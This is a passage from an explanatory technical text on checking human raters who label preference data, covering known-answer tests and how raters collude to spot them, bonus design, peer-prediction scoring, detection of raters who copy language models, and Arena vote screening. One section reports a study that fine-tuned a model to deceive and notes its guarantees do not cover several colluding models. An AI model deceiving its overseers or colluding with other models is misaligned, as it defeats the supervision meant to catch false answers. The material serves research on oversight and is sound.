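2. A shared server counts how many times it has received each fingerprint, treating near-identical ones as the same question.
3. Once the counts separate into a common group and a rare group, the plug-in flags the common items as likely tests.
4. The raters answer the flagged items carefully and click through the rest.

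The raters never share their answers, and the fingerprints don't reveal the content of the items. Making small changes to each test question doesn't help the developer much, because similar questions have similar fingerprints.

Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on the logs of two real labelling jobs. In the larger one, 230 raters had made 76,183 judgments and 4.3% of the questions were tests. Once the server had enough data, the raters needed to answer only about half the items on each page. Their average accuracy on the tests fell by 4% but stayed above the 70% pass mark. In some versions of the other job, they could skip four out of five items. These results assume that every rater colludes. If only some do, the server collects fewer fingerprints and takes longer to find the tests.

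Real raters may also use such information less cynically. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, reports a later experiment in which raters with the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

A larger pool of tests is an expensive defence because someone has to write them. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of tests from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the cost of one job. They think keeping the same raters for longer is more promising. A rater never sees the same test twice, so a few long-serving raters expose each test less often than many newcomers who all take an entry test.

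Choosing test questions by reward-model certainty makes a large pool easier to build, but the pool has to be far larger than the few tens to a hundred questions that Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest. If 1,000 raters each answer 30 tests from a pool of 100, each test appears 300 times, while an ordinary item may appear three times. To hide the tests completely, the developer would need a pool of 10,000, so that each test also appeared only three times. That is a tenth of a dataset of 100,000 pairs, and too many for experts to screen one by one.

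Audits are immune to this attack because the developer can choose which items to check after the rater has submitted answers. Repeated items are partly vulnerable because a rater can recognize an item the second time it appears, though only after submitting the first answer.

### Choosing and combining checks

The last column of the table gives the number of checked items needed to estimate η with a standard error of ten percentage points when its true value is 80%.

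| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Cost of each check | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Carelessness, and mistakes that the expert recognizes | Mistakes that the expert shares | One expert judgment | 180 if q and e are 90%, 710 if they are 80% |
| Repeated item | Carelessness | Consistent mistakes and fixed habits | One extra label from the rater | 40 if careful raters match 99% of the time, 710 if they match 68% of the time |
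| Known-answer question | Carelessness, and ignorance if the question is hard enough | Ignorance of anything the questions don't cover | One extra label, plus a share of the cost of establishing the answer | 36 if careful raters always get it right |

A developer can learn more by combining these checks. A rater who gives matching answers on 97% of repeated items but is right on only 55% of hard medical questions is careful but uninformed about medicine, and could do good work on another subject. A rater who matches on only 60% of clear-cut repeats probably isn't reading the responses, so a change of subject won't help. Expert time is then best spent on raters whose results are ambiguous and on items where consistent raters disagree.

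### Why a pass mark invites less effort

Developers often offer a bonus to raters who pass these checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model, in which the developer sets the terms of pay and the rater then chooses η by weighing expected pay against effort.

Suppose a rater gets a bonus for scoring at least 90% on known-answer questions. With 100 questions, the rater needs a true accuracy of about 94.5% to have a 98% chance of passing, because luck has a large effect on the score. With 2,500 questions, a little over 91% is enough. Accuracy above that level brings almost no extra pay, so the rater has a reason to take less care. Adding questions therefore lets raters work closer to the pass mark, and a developer who wants 94.5% accuracy has to raise the mark.

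This makes bonus schemes less efficient than ordinary statistics would suggest. If a rater's effort were fixed safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. But the rater uses up the safety margin, keeping only a gap of order √(log n / n) above the mark. The chance of missing the bonus then shrinks much more slowly, at a rate of order

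1/√(n log n)

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove this for agreement counts, and Liu, Cai and colleagues extend it to a broad class of statistical estimates of effort.

Raters dislike uncertain pay, so the developer must pay more on average to hire someone who might lose the bonus through bad luck. The developer's loss, compared with observing η directly, is therefore also of order 1/√(n log n).

### Pay in proportion to measured quality

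The alternative is pay that rises linearly with the score. If a perfect score earns a $20 bonus, each percentage point is worth 20 cents, whether the rater goes from 80% to 81% or from 95% to 96%. Raters have no threshold that they can reduce their effort to just meet, and luck changes their pay only a little. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the developer's loss is then of order 1/n, and that no other payment scheme can achieve a better rate.

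Raising the number of checked items from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a pass-or-fail bonus. These rates describe how fast the losses shrink, not how large they are to begin with. Better checks help in the same way as more checks. Under linear pay, the loss is proportional to 1/(In), where

I = c²/(1 − c²η²)

is the information in one check. The value of c is c̄ for an audit, 1 − δ for a repeated item, and close to 1 for a good known-answer question.

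The results depend on several assumptions:

- Raters are averse to risk, and each further increase in care costs them at least as much effort as the last.
- They can choose any level of care between 0 and 1, and they apply it equally to checked and unchecked items.
- The developer knows enough about their preferences to predict how they will respond to a payment scheme.

If raters cared only about average pay, linear pay would eliminate the loss with any number of checks, because luck wouldn't matter to them. Frick, Iijima and Ishii proved that if raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially as checks were added, because the developer could place the pass mark in the gap between two levels. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider a continuous choice of effort more realistic for raters, who can always read a little less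 closely.

Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that linear pay also gives the developer less clear control over raters' effort than a pass mark does, because raters will stay close to a pass mark. Under linear pay, each rater stops when another point is no longer worth the effort, which may be below the standard the developer needs.

One compromise is a scheme with several tiers of consequences. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) studied known-answer questions that give raters feedback, in tasks such as marking the objects in an image. Testing raters both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone. Adding warnings and bonuses improved quality further. The best version had several tiers of consequences and adjusted the testing as it went along.

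Any payment tied to a check gives raters a reason to supply what the check measures. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater who isn't careful flips a coin, so paying for consistency always encourages care. But if matching answers on repeated items earn a bonus, a real rater can collect all of it without reading by always choosing the longer response. Repeated items are therefore safer as a private diagnostic than as a basis for pay. Bonuses fit better with audits and well-hidden known-answer questions, where a rater who always chooses the longer response loses money whenever the shorter one is better.

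## Scoring raters against their peers, and catching those who copy a language model

Bonuses based on audits or known-answer questions require an expert or an answer key. A developer with neither can pay raters according to how their labels relate to other raters' labels, an approach called peer prediction. The accuracy estimates described earlier also rely on agreement, but they treat raters' behaviour as fixed. A payment scheme has to work even when raters know how the developer scores them and choose their answers accordingly.

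### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same answer to an item. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items with two possible answers. If both always click A, they agree on 100% without reading any of the items.

Raters can gain from this even without coordinating. Suppose they sort comments into toxic and harmless, and 5% of the comments are toxic. A rater who is right 80% of the time, paired with an honest and equally accurate peer, earns the payment on 68% of comments. If the same rater always answered "harmless", they would earn it on 77%, because the honest peer says "harmless" 77% of the time.

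Output agreement is worst for raters who know something that others don't. A nurse who spots a dangerous error that most raters miss, for example, loses money by reporting it.

### Scoring a prediction instead of a match

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a scheme that removes this penalty. The developer uses each rater's report to calculate the probability that another rater, the reference rater, will give each possible answer. The developer then pays the first rater according to how well these probabilities predicted the reference rater's actual answer. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the developer had assigned to that answer.

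In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. People have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. One rater has a bad experience. The next rater still has a 54% chance of a good one, so under output agreement the first rater would do better to report "good". Under the logarithmic rule, the expected scores are

report "bad": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

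report "good": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

A report of "good" leads the developer to predict a 71% chance of another good experience, which the rater knows is too high. The honest report leads to the prediction the rater believes, so it scores better even though it is less likely to match.

The developer can add a constant to make every payment positive. Multiplying all the scores by a larger number gives raters more reason to work carefully. It can also outweigh a rater's outside interest in a particular answer, up to the amount the developer is willing to pay.

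The scheme requires the developer and the raters to agree on how common each type of item is and how often each type produces each answer. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from past ratings. If a rater privately knows that a batch is unusually bad, the developer's calculation no longer matches the rater's beliefs, and a false report may pay more. One remedy is to let raters state such beliefs before they see the item.

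Even when these conditions hold, honest reporting is only one equilibrium, and raters can score higher in an uninformative one. In the example, raters who all report honestly average about −0.63. If they all say "good" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. This equilibrium is stable because a single rater who switched to "bad" would get −0.62.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a scheme that doesn't require the developer to know how answers are related. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of raters will give each answer. The score for an answer is

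log(actual share of raters who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is geometric. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

This applies the "surprisingly popular" comparison to an individual's pay. If 30% of raters choose the nurse's answer and everyone predicted 15%, that answer scores log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The majority's answer scores log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19.

Raters can expect to score better by answering honestly because they reasonably treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's. A rater who prefers the plainer response expects that preference to be more common than other raters predict.

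This reasoning requires raters to share starting beliefs, so that their predictions differ only because of what each noticed. It also requires many raters per item and a second question about each item, which makes it expensive to use for preference labels.

In a field test by John and colleagues, psychologists who were told about the truth serum's incentives admitted to questionable research practices more often than a control group. The survey was anonymous and nobody knew the true rates, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that the psychologists told about the incentives answered more honestly.

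### Correlated agreement

A developer whose raters each label many items can discourage empty agreement without asking for predictions. The correlated-agreement score, which Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, generalizes an earlier method by Dasgupta and Ghosh. With two possible answers, it is

(how often two raters agree on the same item) − (how often one rater's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item)

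Two raters who are each right 80% of the time on balanced items agree on 68% of shared items. Their answers to different items match 50% of the time, so each rater scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always answer "A" match 100% of the time on both shared and different items, so they score 0. Raters who guess at random score 0.50 − 0.50, which is also 0.

More generally, if a share w of items has the correct answer A, and b is 2p − 1 for a rater of accuracy p, the expected score is

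2w(1 − w) b_i b_j

On balanced items this is half of b_i b_j, the product the developer can recover from agreement rates. On the toxic comments, w is 0.05 and two honest raters score only 0.03. That is still higher than the 0 for always answering "harmless", but the difference is harder to detect.

When there are more than two possible answers, the developer first finds which pairs of answers two raters give more often on the same item than on different items, and counts those pairs as agreement. For example, "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" would probably count as agreement, so a rater wouldn't lose credit for a small difference in strength of preference.

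The guarantee is that if everyone answers honestly, no rater can expect to gain by doing otherwise. No other combination of strategies has a higher expected score, and answering without looking at the items always has a lower one. This holds under several conditions:

- The items come from the same mix, and raters treat them alike instead of using a different strategy for each.
- The developer knows, or can estimate accurately, which pairs of answers go together when raters are honest.
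- Raters care only about their average score.
- Raters have no easy way to coordinate that depends on the item itself.

Other combinations can tie with honesty, because these scores have the same ambiguity of sign as agreement rates.

The last condition is the weakest. If the longer response is equally likely to be A or B, raters who always choose it agree 100% of the time on shared items and 50% of the time when their answers to different items are compared. They therefore score 0.50, nearly three times the score of honest raters who are right 80% of the time.

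### What people did in an experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people paid by peer prediction settle on honest answers. Nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk played a game in which each player secretly received a sweet from one of two types of house. One type gave out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other gave out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Players then said which sweet they had received, and their pay depended on what they and the other players said.

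Most groups had three or four players, who couldn't communicate but saw a summary of the previous rounds' claims. They played 20 or 30 rounds under one of four payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium. In a fifth condition, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all make the same claim | Average pay if all are honest | How games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
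| 1 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | About 46% with everyone claiming M&M's, 5% or fewer with everyone honest |
| 2 | $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% with everyone claiming gummy bears, fewer than 4% with everyone honest |
| 3 | $0.80 for either | $0.90 | Fewer than 5% with three players making one claim and the fourth the other, none with everyone honest |
| 4 | $0.15 for either | $0.50 | Fewer than 2% with everyone claiming M&M's, none with everyone honest |

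The first two rules paid more for empty agreement than for honesty, and many groups found the better-paid strategy within 20 rounds. Under the third and fourth rules, making identical claims was unprofitable, and players mostly stopped doing it, but they didn't become honest. More than half of the players under the third rule used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

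With flat pay, two thirds of players told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes about as much effort as answering strategically.

Labelling differs from this game in ways that could make peer scoring work better or worse. The players knew which sweet they had received, whereas raters must read two responses to form an opinion, so flat pay gives them a reason to guess. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and players could see the payment table throughout. Raters would find it harder to coordinate if the developer kept the formula and other raters' answers private. The experiment also didn't test correlated agreement, under which always making the same claim earns nothing. It is good evidence that people find profitable empty equilibria, but weaker evidence about schemes that make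 those equilibria unprofitable.

### Why luck in the scores affects honesty

These guarantees concern average scores, so they can fail if raters dislike risk or if the developer pays a bonus only above a pass mark. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that none of the existing schemes they examined makes honesty the best strategy for raters under every payment rule that rises with the score, without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

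One of those schemes, the peer truth serum, pays more for matching on a rare answer. A match earns 1/R, where R is the share of honest labels that give that answer. In the toxic comments example, with raters who are right 80% of the time, 23% of labels are "toxic" because of the raters' mistakes, so a match on "toxic" earns 1/0.23, or about 4.35.

An honest rater earns an average of 1.10 per comment, and one who always says "toxic" earns 1.00. But the honest rater gets the top payment on only 7% of comments, compared with 23% for the other. If a bonus depended on getting the top payment on a single comment, raters would do best by calling everything toxic. Averaging over many comments reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

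The developer can fix this by rescaling each score to lie between 0 and 1 and using it as the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two possible outcomes, every rater who prefers more money wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Miller and colleagues had suggested the same method for risk-averse raters.

Lotteries add luck, however, and so make it harder to tell good raters from bad ones. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues measure this cost with a quantity called sensitivity:

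sensitivity = (increase in expected score per unit of effort) / (standard deviation of the score)

They recover some of the lost sensitivity by dividing a rater's items into groups, holding a separate lottery for each group and averaging the results.

Enforced agreement is another new scheme, proposed for questions with two answers. The developer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a rater's labels and randomly changes surplus answers until the numbers fit. If the target is 50 of each and a rater answers A on 60 out of 100 items, the developer changes 10 of those answers to B before counting agreements. If a rater always answers A, the developer changes 50 at random, which leaves the equivalent of coin flips, so raters gain nothing by overusing the common answer. In tests with two possible answers, enforcing an even split was more sensitive in most settings than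 the other schemes that keep raters honest under any increasing payment rule. With three or more answers, enforced agreement no longer guarantees honesty under every such rule.

Even without a lottery, a rater's score is noisy. For two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time, 100 shared balanced items give a correlated-agreement score of 0.18 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to distinguish them from guessers. A rater who is right 70% of the time would score 0.12 against the same peer, so distinguishing a 70% rater from an 80% rater takes several hundred items.

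### When the answer format is too coarse

Most of this theory assumes that a rater's opinion comes in the same categories as the labels, but real opinions are finer-grained. For example, a rater may think a response is barely good enough, but the form offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how this can undermine output agreement. In its main example, each rater's impression of an item is a number that combines the item's true quality with the rater's individual error. Quality and error each follow a standard bell curve centred on zero. The developer asks raters to say "high" if their number is above 0.1.

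If the threshold is 0.1, a rater whose impression is 0.11 should say "high". But this rater knows that average quality is zero and that their own impression is partly error, so they put the chance that a peer's impression exceeds 0.1 at only 48%, which makes "low" slightly more likely to match. Once borderline raters say "low", the threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and the same reasoning applies to a rater just above 0.13. The threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low". A threshold below zero falls until everyone says "high". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it starts the drift.

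Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, the two-answer version of correlated agreement, does better because, under some conditions, the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer become unstable and an informative one is stable. But in many cases there is only one informative threshold, and it depends on how raters' impressions are distributed. So if a developer asks raters to flag only severely harmful responses, the pay scheme may give them an incentive to use a different standard.

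Frongillo and colleagues suggest that the developer can regain some control by asking for a finer answer, such as low, medium or high, scoring it with correlated agreement, and then deciding which answers count as "high". In their bell-curve example, this made more thresholds stable than the two-answer schemes did.

### Raters who use language models

Raters can base their answers on signals that take no effort to get and that other raters can get too. Response length is one such signal, and a language model's opinion is a more useful one because it is often right. Two raters who copy the same model make the same errors, so estimates of accuracy based on agreement fail.

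*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect human data, cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of raters use language models to produce text. The estimate dates from 2023 and comes from people writing summaries on Mechanical Turk, so it is a poor guide to preference labels today. Models are far better now, but choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to cheat. Software that looks for machine-like writing can't help with preference labels, because a click contains no text to analyze.

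Correlated agreement scores a lone copier below honest raters, but it scores copiers above them when enough raters copy the same model. Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time on balanced items, and copiers all copy a model that is right 70% of the time. A copier scores 0.12 against an honest rater and 0.50 against another copier. An honest rater scores 0.18 against another honest rater and 0.12 against a copier. If the developer pairs raters at random, copiers score higher on average than honest raters once they make up about 14% of the workforce.

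### Counting only agreement that a model doesn't predict

Zhang, Pang and colleagues remove the copiers' advantage by asking a language model the same questions. The developer doesn't penalize raters for agreeing with the model, since honest raters often will. Instead, the score measures how much two raters agree beyond what the model's answers predict. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Collect a language model's answer to each item, or to a sample of items.
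2. Sort the items into groups according to the model's answer, so that one group contains every item on which the model chose A and another every item on which it chose B.
3. Within each group, calculate the rater's correlated-agreement score against randomly chosen peers. Take both the shared item and the different item from that group.
4. Average the group scores, weighting each by its share of the items.

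In the group of items where the model chose A, a rater who copies the model always answers A. Two such raters agree 100% of the time, whether their answers are compared on the same item or on different items, so each scores 0.

Honest raters still make different choices within the group. The model is right on 70% of these items, so A is correct on 70%. Two honest raters agree on 68% of shared items, as before. Each says A on 62% of the group's items, so their answers to different items match 53% of the time. They score 0.15, slightly less than the 0.18 they get from ordinary correlated agreement.

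This example assumes that the developer and the copiers get identical answers from the model, but a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose each request has a 5% chance of returning the opposite of the model's usual answer. Two copiers then score 0.08, because they sometimes agree on an answer that differs from the one the developer got. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time score 0.16, but those who are right only 70% of the time score 0.07, slightly less than the copiers. The method therefore depends on honest raters agreeing often enough in ways that the model's answers don't predict.

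### Which assumptions failed

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees, which require different assumptions. The broader one covers every strategy, including those that blend a rater's own judgment with a model's answer. For example, a rater might call a comment toxic if either they consider it toxic or the model labels it toxic. To rule out gains from such strategies, the developer's sample must account for nearly everything that copiers' answers have in common, both with one another and with the truth.

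The narrower guarantee covers raters who answer honestly on some items and copy or guess on the rest. It requires only that, after allowing for the developer's sample, two honest raters have more in common than two copiers, or than a copier and an honest rater.

To test these assumptions, Zhang, Pang and colleagues collected answers from five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral. The models judged the preference pairs in MultiPref and 3,459 social media comments that raters had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. Each model answered every item three times, so that one set of answers could represent the developer's sample and the other two could represent two raters copying the model.

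The assumption behind the broader guarantee failed because copiers' answers remained correlated even when the developer's sample came from the same model. The assumption behind the narrower guarantee generally held when the developer sampled the model the copiers used. The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where the remaining correlation was 0.256 between two copiers and 0.225 between two human raters. When the developer sampled a different model, a copier's answers often still had much in common with those of human raters, so choosing the wrong model weakens the protection.

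A developer who doesn't know which language model raters are copying can repeat the calculation with several candidate models and keep each rater's lowest score. Honest raters should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly when the developer tries the model they copied. This worked in a test where copiers chose between two models at random.

### How well the score finds copiers

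Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the original raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of raters were copiers, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common answer on nine items out of ten. They treated the remaining raters as honest, although some of them may have cheated too.

The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the method tends to rank cheats above honest raters. The table gives the average AUC on the preference data.

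| Model copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

On preference labels, the conditioned score did much better than the Dawid-Skene model only when raters copied GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Its AUC was then 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Dawid-Skene. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the conditioned score's AUC was at most 0.77 and Dawid-Skene's was at most 0.41, so Dawid-Skene sometimes ranked most cheats above honest raters. With the four weaker models, Dawid-Skene did equally well or slightly better, probably because those models' choices differed so much from human ones that raters who copied them were easy to spot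 even without conditioning.

On the three sets of comment labels, the conditioned score had the highest average AUC for most of the models, including GPT-4. It beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model even when the developer had the model's answers to only half the items, and in some cases answers to a fifth were enough.

An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify accusing individual raters. Suppose 10% of raters cheat, and the scores of cheats and honest raters follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 80% of cheats would also flag about 27% of honest raters, so three quarters of the people flagged would be honest. A low score therefore justifies checking a rater's work, for example with an audit, but doesn't prove copying.

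The method also can't distinguish a rater who lets a model do the work from one who uses it to check a fact and then judges carefully. Zhang, Pang and colleagues leave that distinction to future work. They also tried extending the method to written answers, using reviews of scientific papers. They turned each review into a list of 19 judgments, removed whatever it shared with a model's review, and compared what was left. This detected simulated cheating better than comparing the reviews directly, but they see much room for improvement.

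### Whether this still works with current models

All five models are now old, and any rater can use much stronger ones. Copying from those may be harder to detect, since GPT-4, the best of the five, was the only exception to the narrower assumption and the hardest to detect on preference labels.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 people online to classify texts from published studies. Each person labelled 20 texts, half chosen because language models agreed about them and half because models disagreed. Agreement between models and the other human raters closely tracked agreement among those raters, on both easier and harder tasks. The online recruits agreed with those raters less. A developer who looked only at agreement would therefore tend to rank someone who copied a current model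 above an honest recruit. The study didn't test the conditioned score.

A stronger model also leaves less agreement for the conditioned score to measure. In the worked example, two honest raters who are right 80% of the time score 0.15 when the model is right on 70% of items. They score 0.03 if the model is right on 95%, and less than 0.01 if it is right on 99%. MultiPref raters labelled about 180 items each, and with that many items and one peer per item, a score of 0.03 would be barely larger than its standard error.

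On such items, the remaining agreement may also be misleading. If a model is nearly always right, human raters who agree with one another against it may share a mistake. Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then reward the wrong people. A developer loses little by giving up the method on these items, since the developer could use the model's answers directly.

The question matters more for tastes and values, where the developer wants to know what people think and a model's answer can't replace theirs. The score could still work there if people share reactions that current models don't predict. It would also help if current models give more consistent answers than older ones, because the developer's sample would then match the copiers' answers more closely. Before relying on the method, a developer can check both conditions with a group of supervised raters who have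 no access to a model and several sets of answers from the models that other raters are likely to use. If the supervised raters don't have clearly more in common than the sets of model answers do, the conditioned score won't separate copiers from honest raters.

### Peer prediction between models

Researchers have also begun to use peer prediction on language models themselves, when no one can reliably judge their answers. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a small model estimates how likely one large model's answer is, first without and then with another large model's answer to the same question. The second large model earns

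log P(first model's answer, given the second's) − log P(first model's answer)

An honest, informative answer should make other answers easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it using scores for how much its answers helped a 135-million-parameter model predict other answers. The larger model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. When they instead asked a small model to grade the answers directly, its grades were worse than random guesses at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

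The basic guarantee assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs, an assumption Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. They prove that an approximate version holds without this assumption if there are enough models with varied beliefs. Their theorems cover a model that deceives on its own but not several that collude. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes without colluding, and their wrong answers would then predict one another.

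## Turning reliability estimates into weights and checking them

Once a developer has estimated a rater's reliability, it can remove the rater, give their labels less weight, invert the labels, send the rater different items, or collect more labels before choosing among these.

### Choosing what to do about a rater

Removing raters makes sense when they don't read the responses, because their future labels won't be worth the pay. Removing a rater who barely beats chance also loses little information. In the optimal weighted vote, a rater who is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.20, about a seventh of the weight of one who is right 80% of the time. The developer can also stop sending a rater new work but still count their old labels at a reduced weight.

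Lower weights suit raters who know something, but less than their colleagues. The developer can easily raise the weights again if later evidence shows these raters are more reliable than estimated. However, weights can also change how much the model learns about each subject. If the only two Korean-speaking raters get half weight, every Korean comparison counts half as much in training. To avoid this, the developer can use weights only to settle disagreements about an item, or rescale them so that each subject keeps its share of the total.

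Inverting the labels of a rater who is right 20% of the time makes 80% of them correct. Ignorance rarely makes people wrong that consistently. A more likely cause is a misread rating scale or a software fault that swaps the two responses, and the developer can often confirm it by asking. Inverting a rater's labels by mistake does more harm than removing them by mistake. If the rater was right 80% of the time, removal only loses their labels, while inversion makes 80% of them wrong.

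Sending raters only items from subjects they judge well works well for someone like a nurse who is good at judging drug doses but bad at judging code. The developer needs enough labels in each subject to estimate the rater's reliability there.

Extra labels help most on items where the weighted vote is close. *Skywork-Reward-V2* directs extra labelling to where its reward model is weakest, selecting up to eight similar pairs for each pair the model gets wrong and one for a pair the model gets right with 90% confidence. Language models guided by human-labelled examples then label the selected pairs.

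### Pulling short records towards the average

If the optimal vote treats a new rater's observed accuracy as their true accuracy, it will invert the labels of a rater who gets two out of five known-answer questions right (40%) and give infinite weight to one who gets all five right. Five answers are too few to justify either decision.

The usual remedy is to combine each record with what the developer knows about raters in general. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b describes how accuracy varies across the workforce, and its average is a/(a + b). If a rater gets r out of n questions right, the adjusted estimate is

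(a + r) / (a + b + n)

This amounts to starting every rater with *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. The table uses *a* = 16 and *b* = 4, which assumes the average rater is right 80% of the time.

| Record | Raw accuracy | Raw weight | Adjusted accuracy | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | Infinite | 84% | 1.66 |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | −0.41 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 2.20 | 88% | 2.02 |
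| 40 of 100 | 40% | −0.41 | 47% | −0.13 |

The two raters with 40% scores now get very different weights. A rater's own record on n questions counts for n/(n + 20) of the estimate, which is a fifth for 5 questions and five sixths for 100.

The 20 in this formula is a + b, and it depends on how much raters really differ. Suppose every rater has answered 20 questions, and their scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. Variances add, so real differences account for another 8.7. If m is the average accuracy and s is the standard deviation of the real differences, then

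a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

which is about 20 here. If real differences were only 5 points, a + b would be 63, and short records would count for even less.

Adjusting reliability estimates toward a single average can mislead if the workforce mixes specialists with people who click at random, because few raters are near the middle. In that case, the developer can estimate a separate average for each group. Adjustment also gives newcomers close to average influence, so a rater with a bad record can gain by opening a new account. This takes more work if each account must submit a minimum number of labels before any of them count.

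### Why most flagged raters may be informed

Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are uninformed, and a test classifies 90% of each group correctly. It flags 45 of the uninformed raters and 95 of the 950 informed ones, so only about a third of the 140 people flagged are uninformed.

If informed raters are right 80% of the time and uninformed ones guess, the flagged raters are right 70% of the time on average. With no other evidence, a flagged rater's label should get about 63% of the weight of an unflagged rater's. Removing all 140 flagged raters would raise average accuracy only from 78.5% to 79.8%, and the developer would lose 14% of its workforce.

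A flag is more useful for choosing whom to test again. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it will again flag about 40 of the 45 uninformed raters and about 10 of the 95 informed ones, so about four out of five raters who fail both tests will be uninformed. But two tests based on agreement tend to misclassify the same raters, so the second test should be of a different kind, such as an expert audit.

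### Detecting anomalous voters on Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test to detect visitors whose votes look unlike other people's. For each vote, p is roughly the share of earlier votes on the same two models that were at least as high on the voting scale. The test adds up −2 log p over a visitor's votes, checks the total at five random points in the first 100 votes, and flags the visitor if any total is too high to be plausibly due to chance.

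If only 10% of earlier voters gave the highest answer, another such vote adds 4.6 to the test statistic. Twenty such votes add 92, well above the threshold of about 60 at the paper's stricter setting. But if two models are evenly matched and nobody votes for a tie, a vote adds at most 1.4, so 20 votes add at most 28. The test can therefore detect people who keep choosing clearly worse responses, but it has almost no power on close pairs, which matter most for the order of the ranking.

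In a small trial, the researchers picked 25 visitors whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 who seemed normal. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the anomalous visitors and one normal one. The paper reports a "90% true positive" rate, which is close to the share of flagged visitors who were anomalous (13 of 14), not the share of anomalous visitors who were flagged (13 of 25). Half of the trial's visitors were anomalous. If only 5% were, the same error rates would flag about 26 anomalous and 38 normal visitors out of every 1,000, so most of those flagged would be normal. One false alarm among 25 normal visitors is too little evidence to estimate the false-alarm rate well. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same test.

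Most Arena votes seem to have been reasonable. Graduate students who fact-checked samples of the comparisons agreed with voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. But a small share of bad votes can still change the ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they followed moved five places. Together, the three models appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so models with more votes would probably move less.

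Filtering raters by how much they agree with each other may not solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to rate answers to open-ended questions, the students agreed very little, so such a filter could not easily distinguish careless raters from careful ones with different views.

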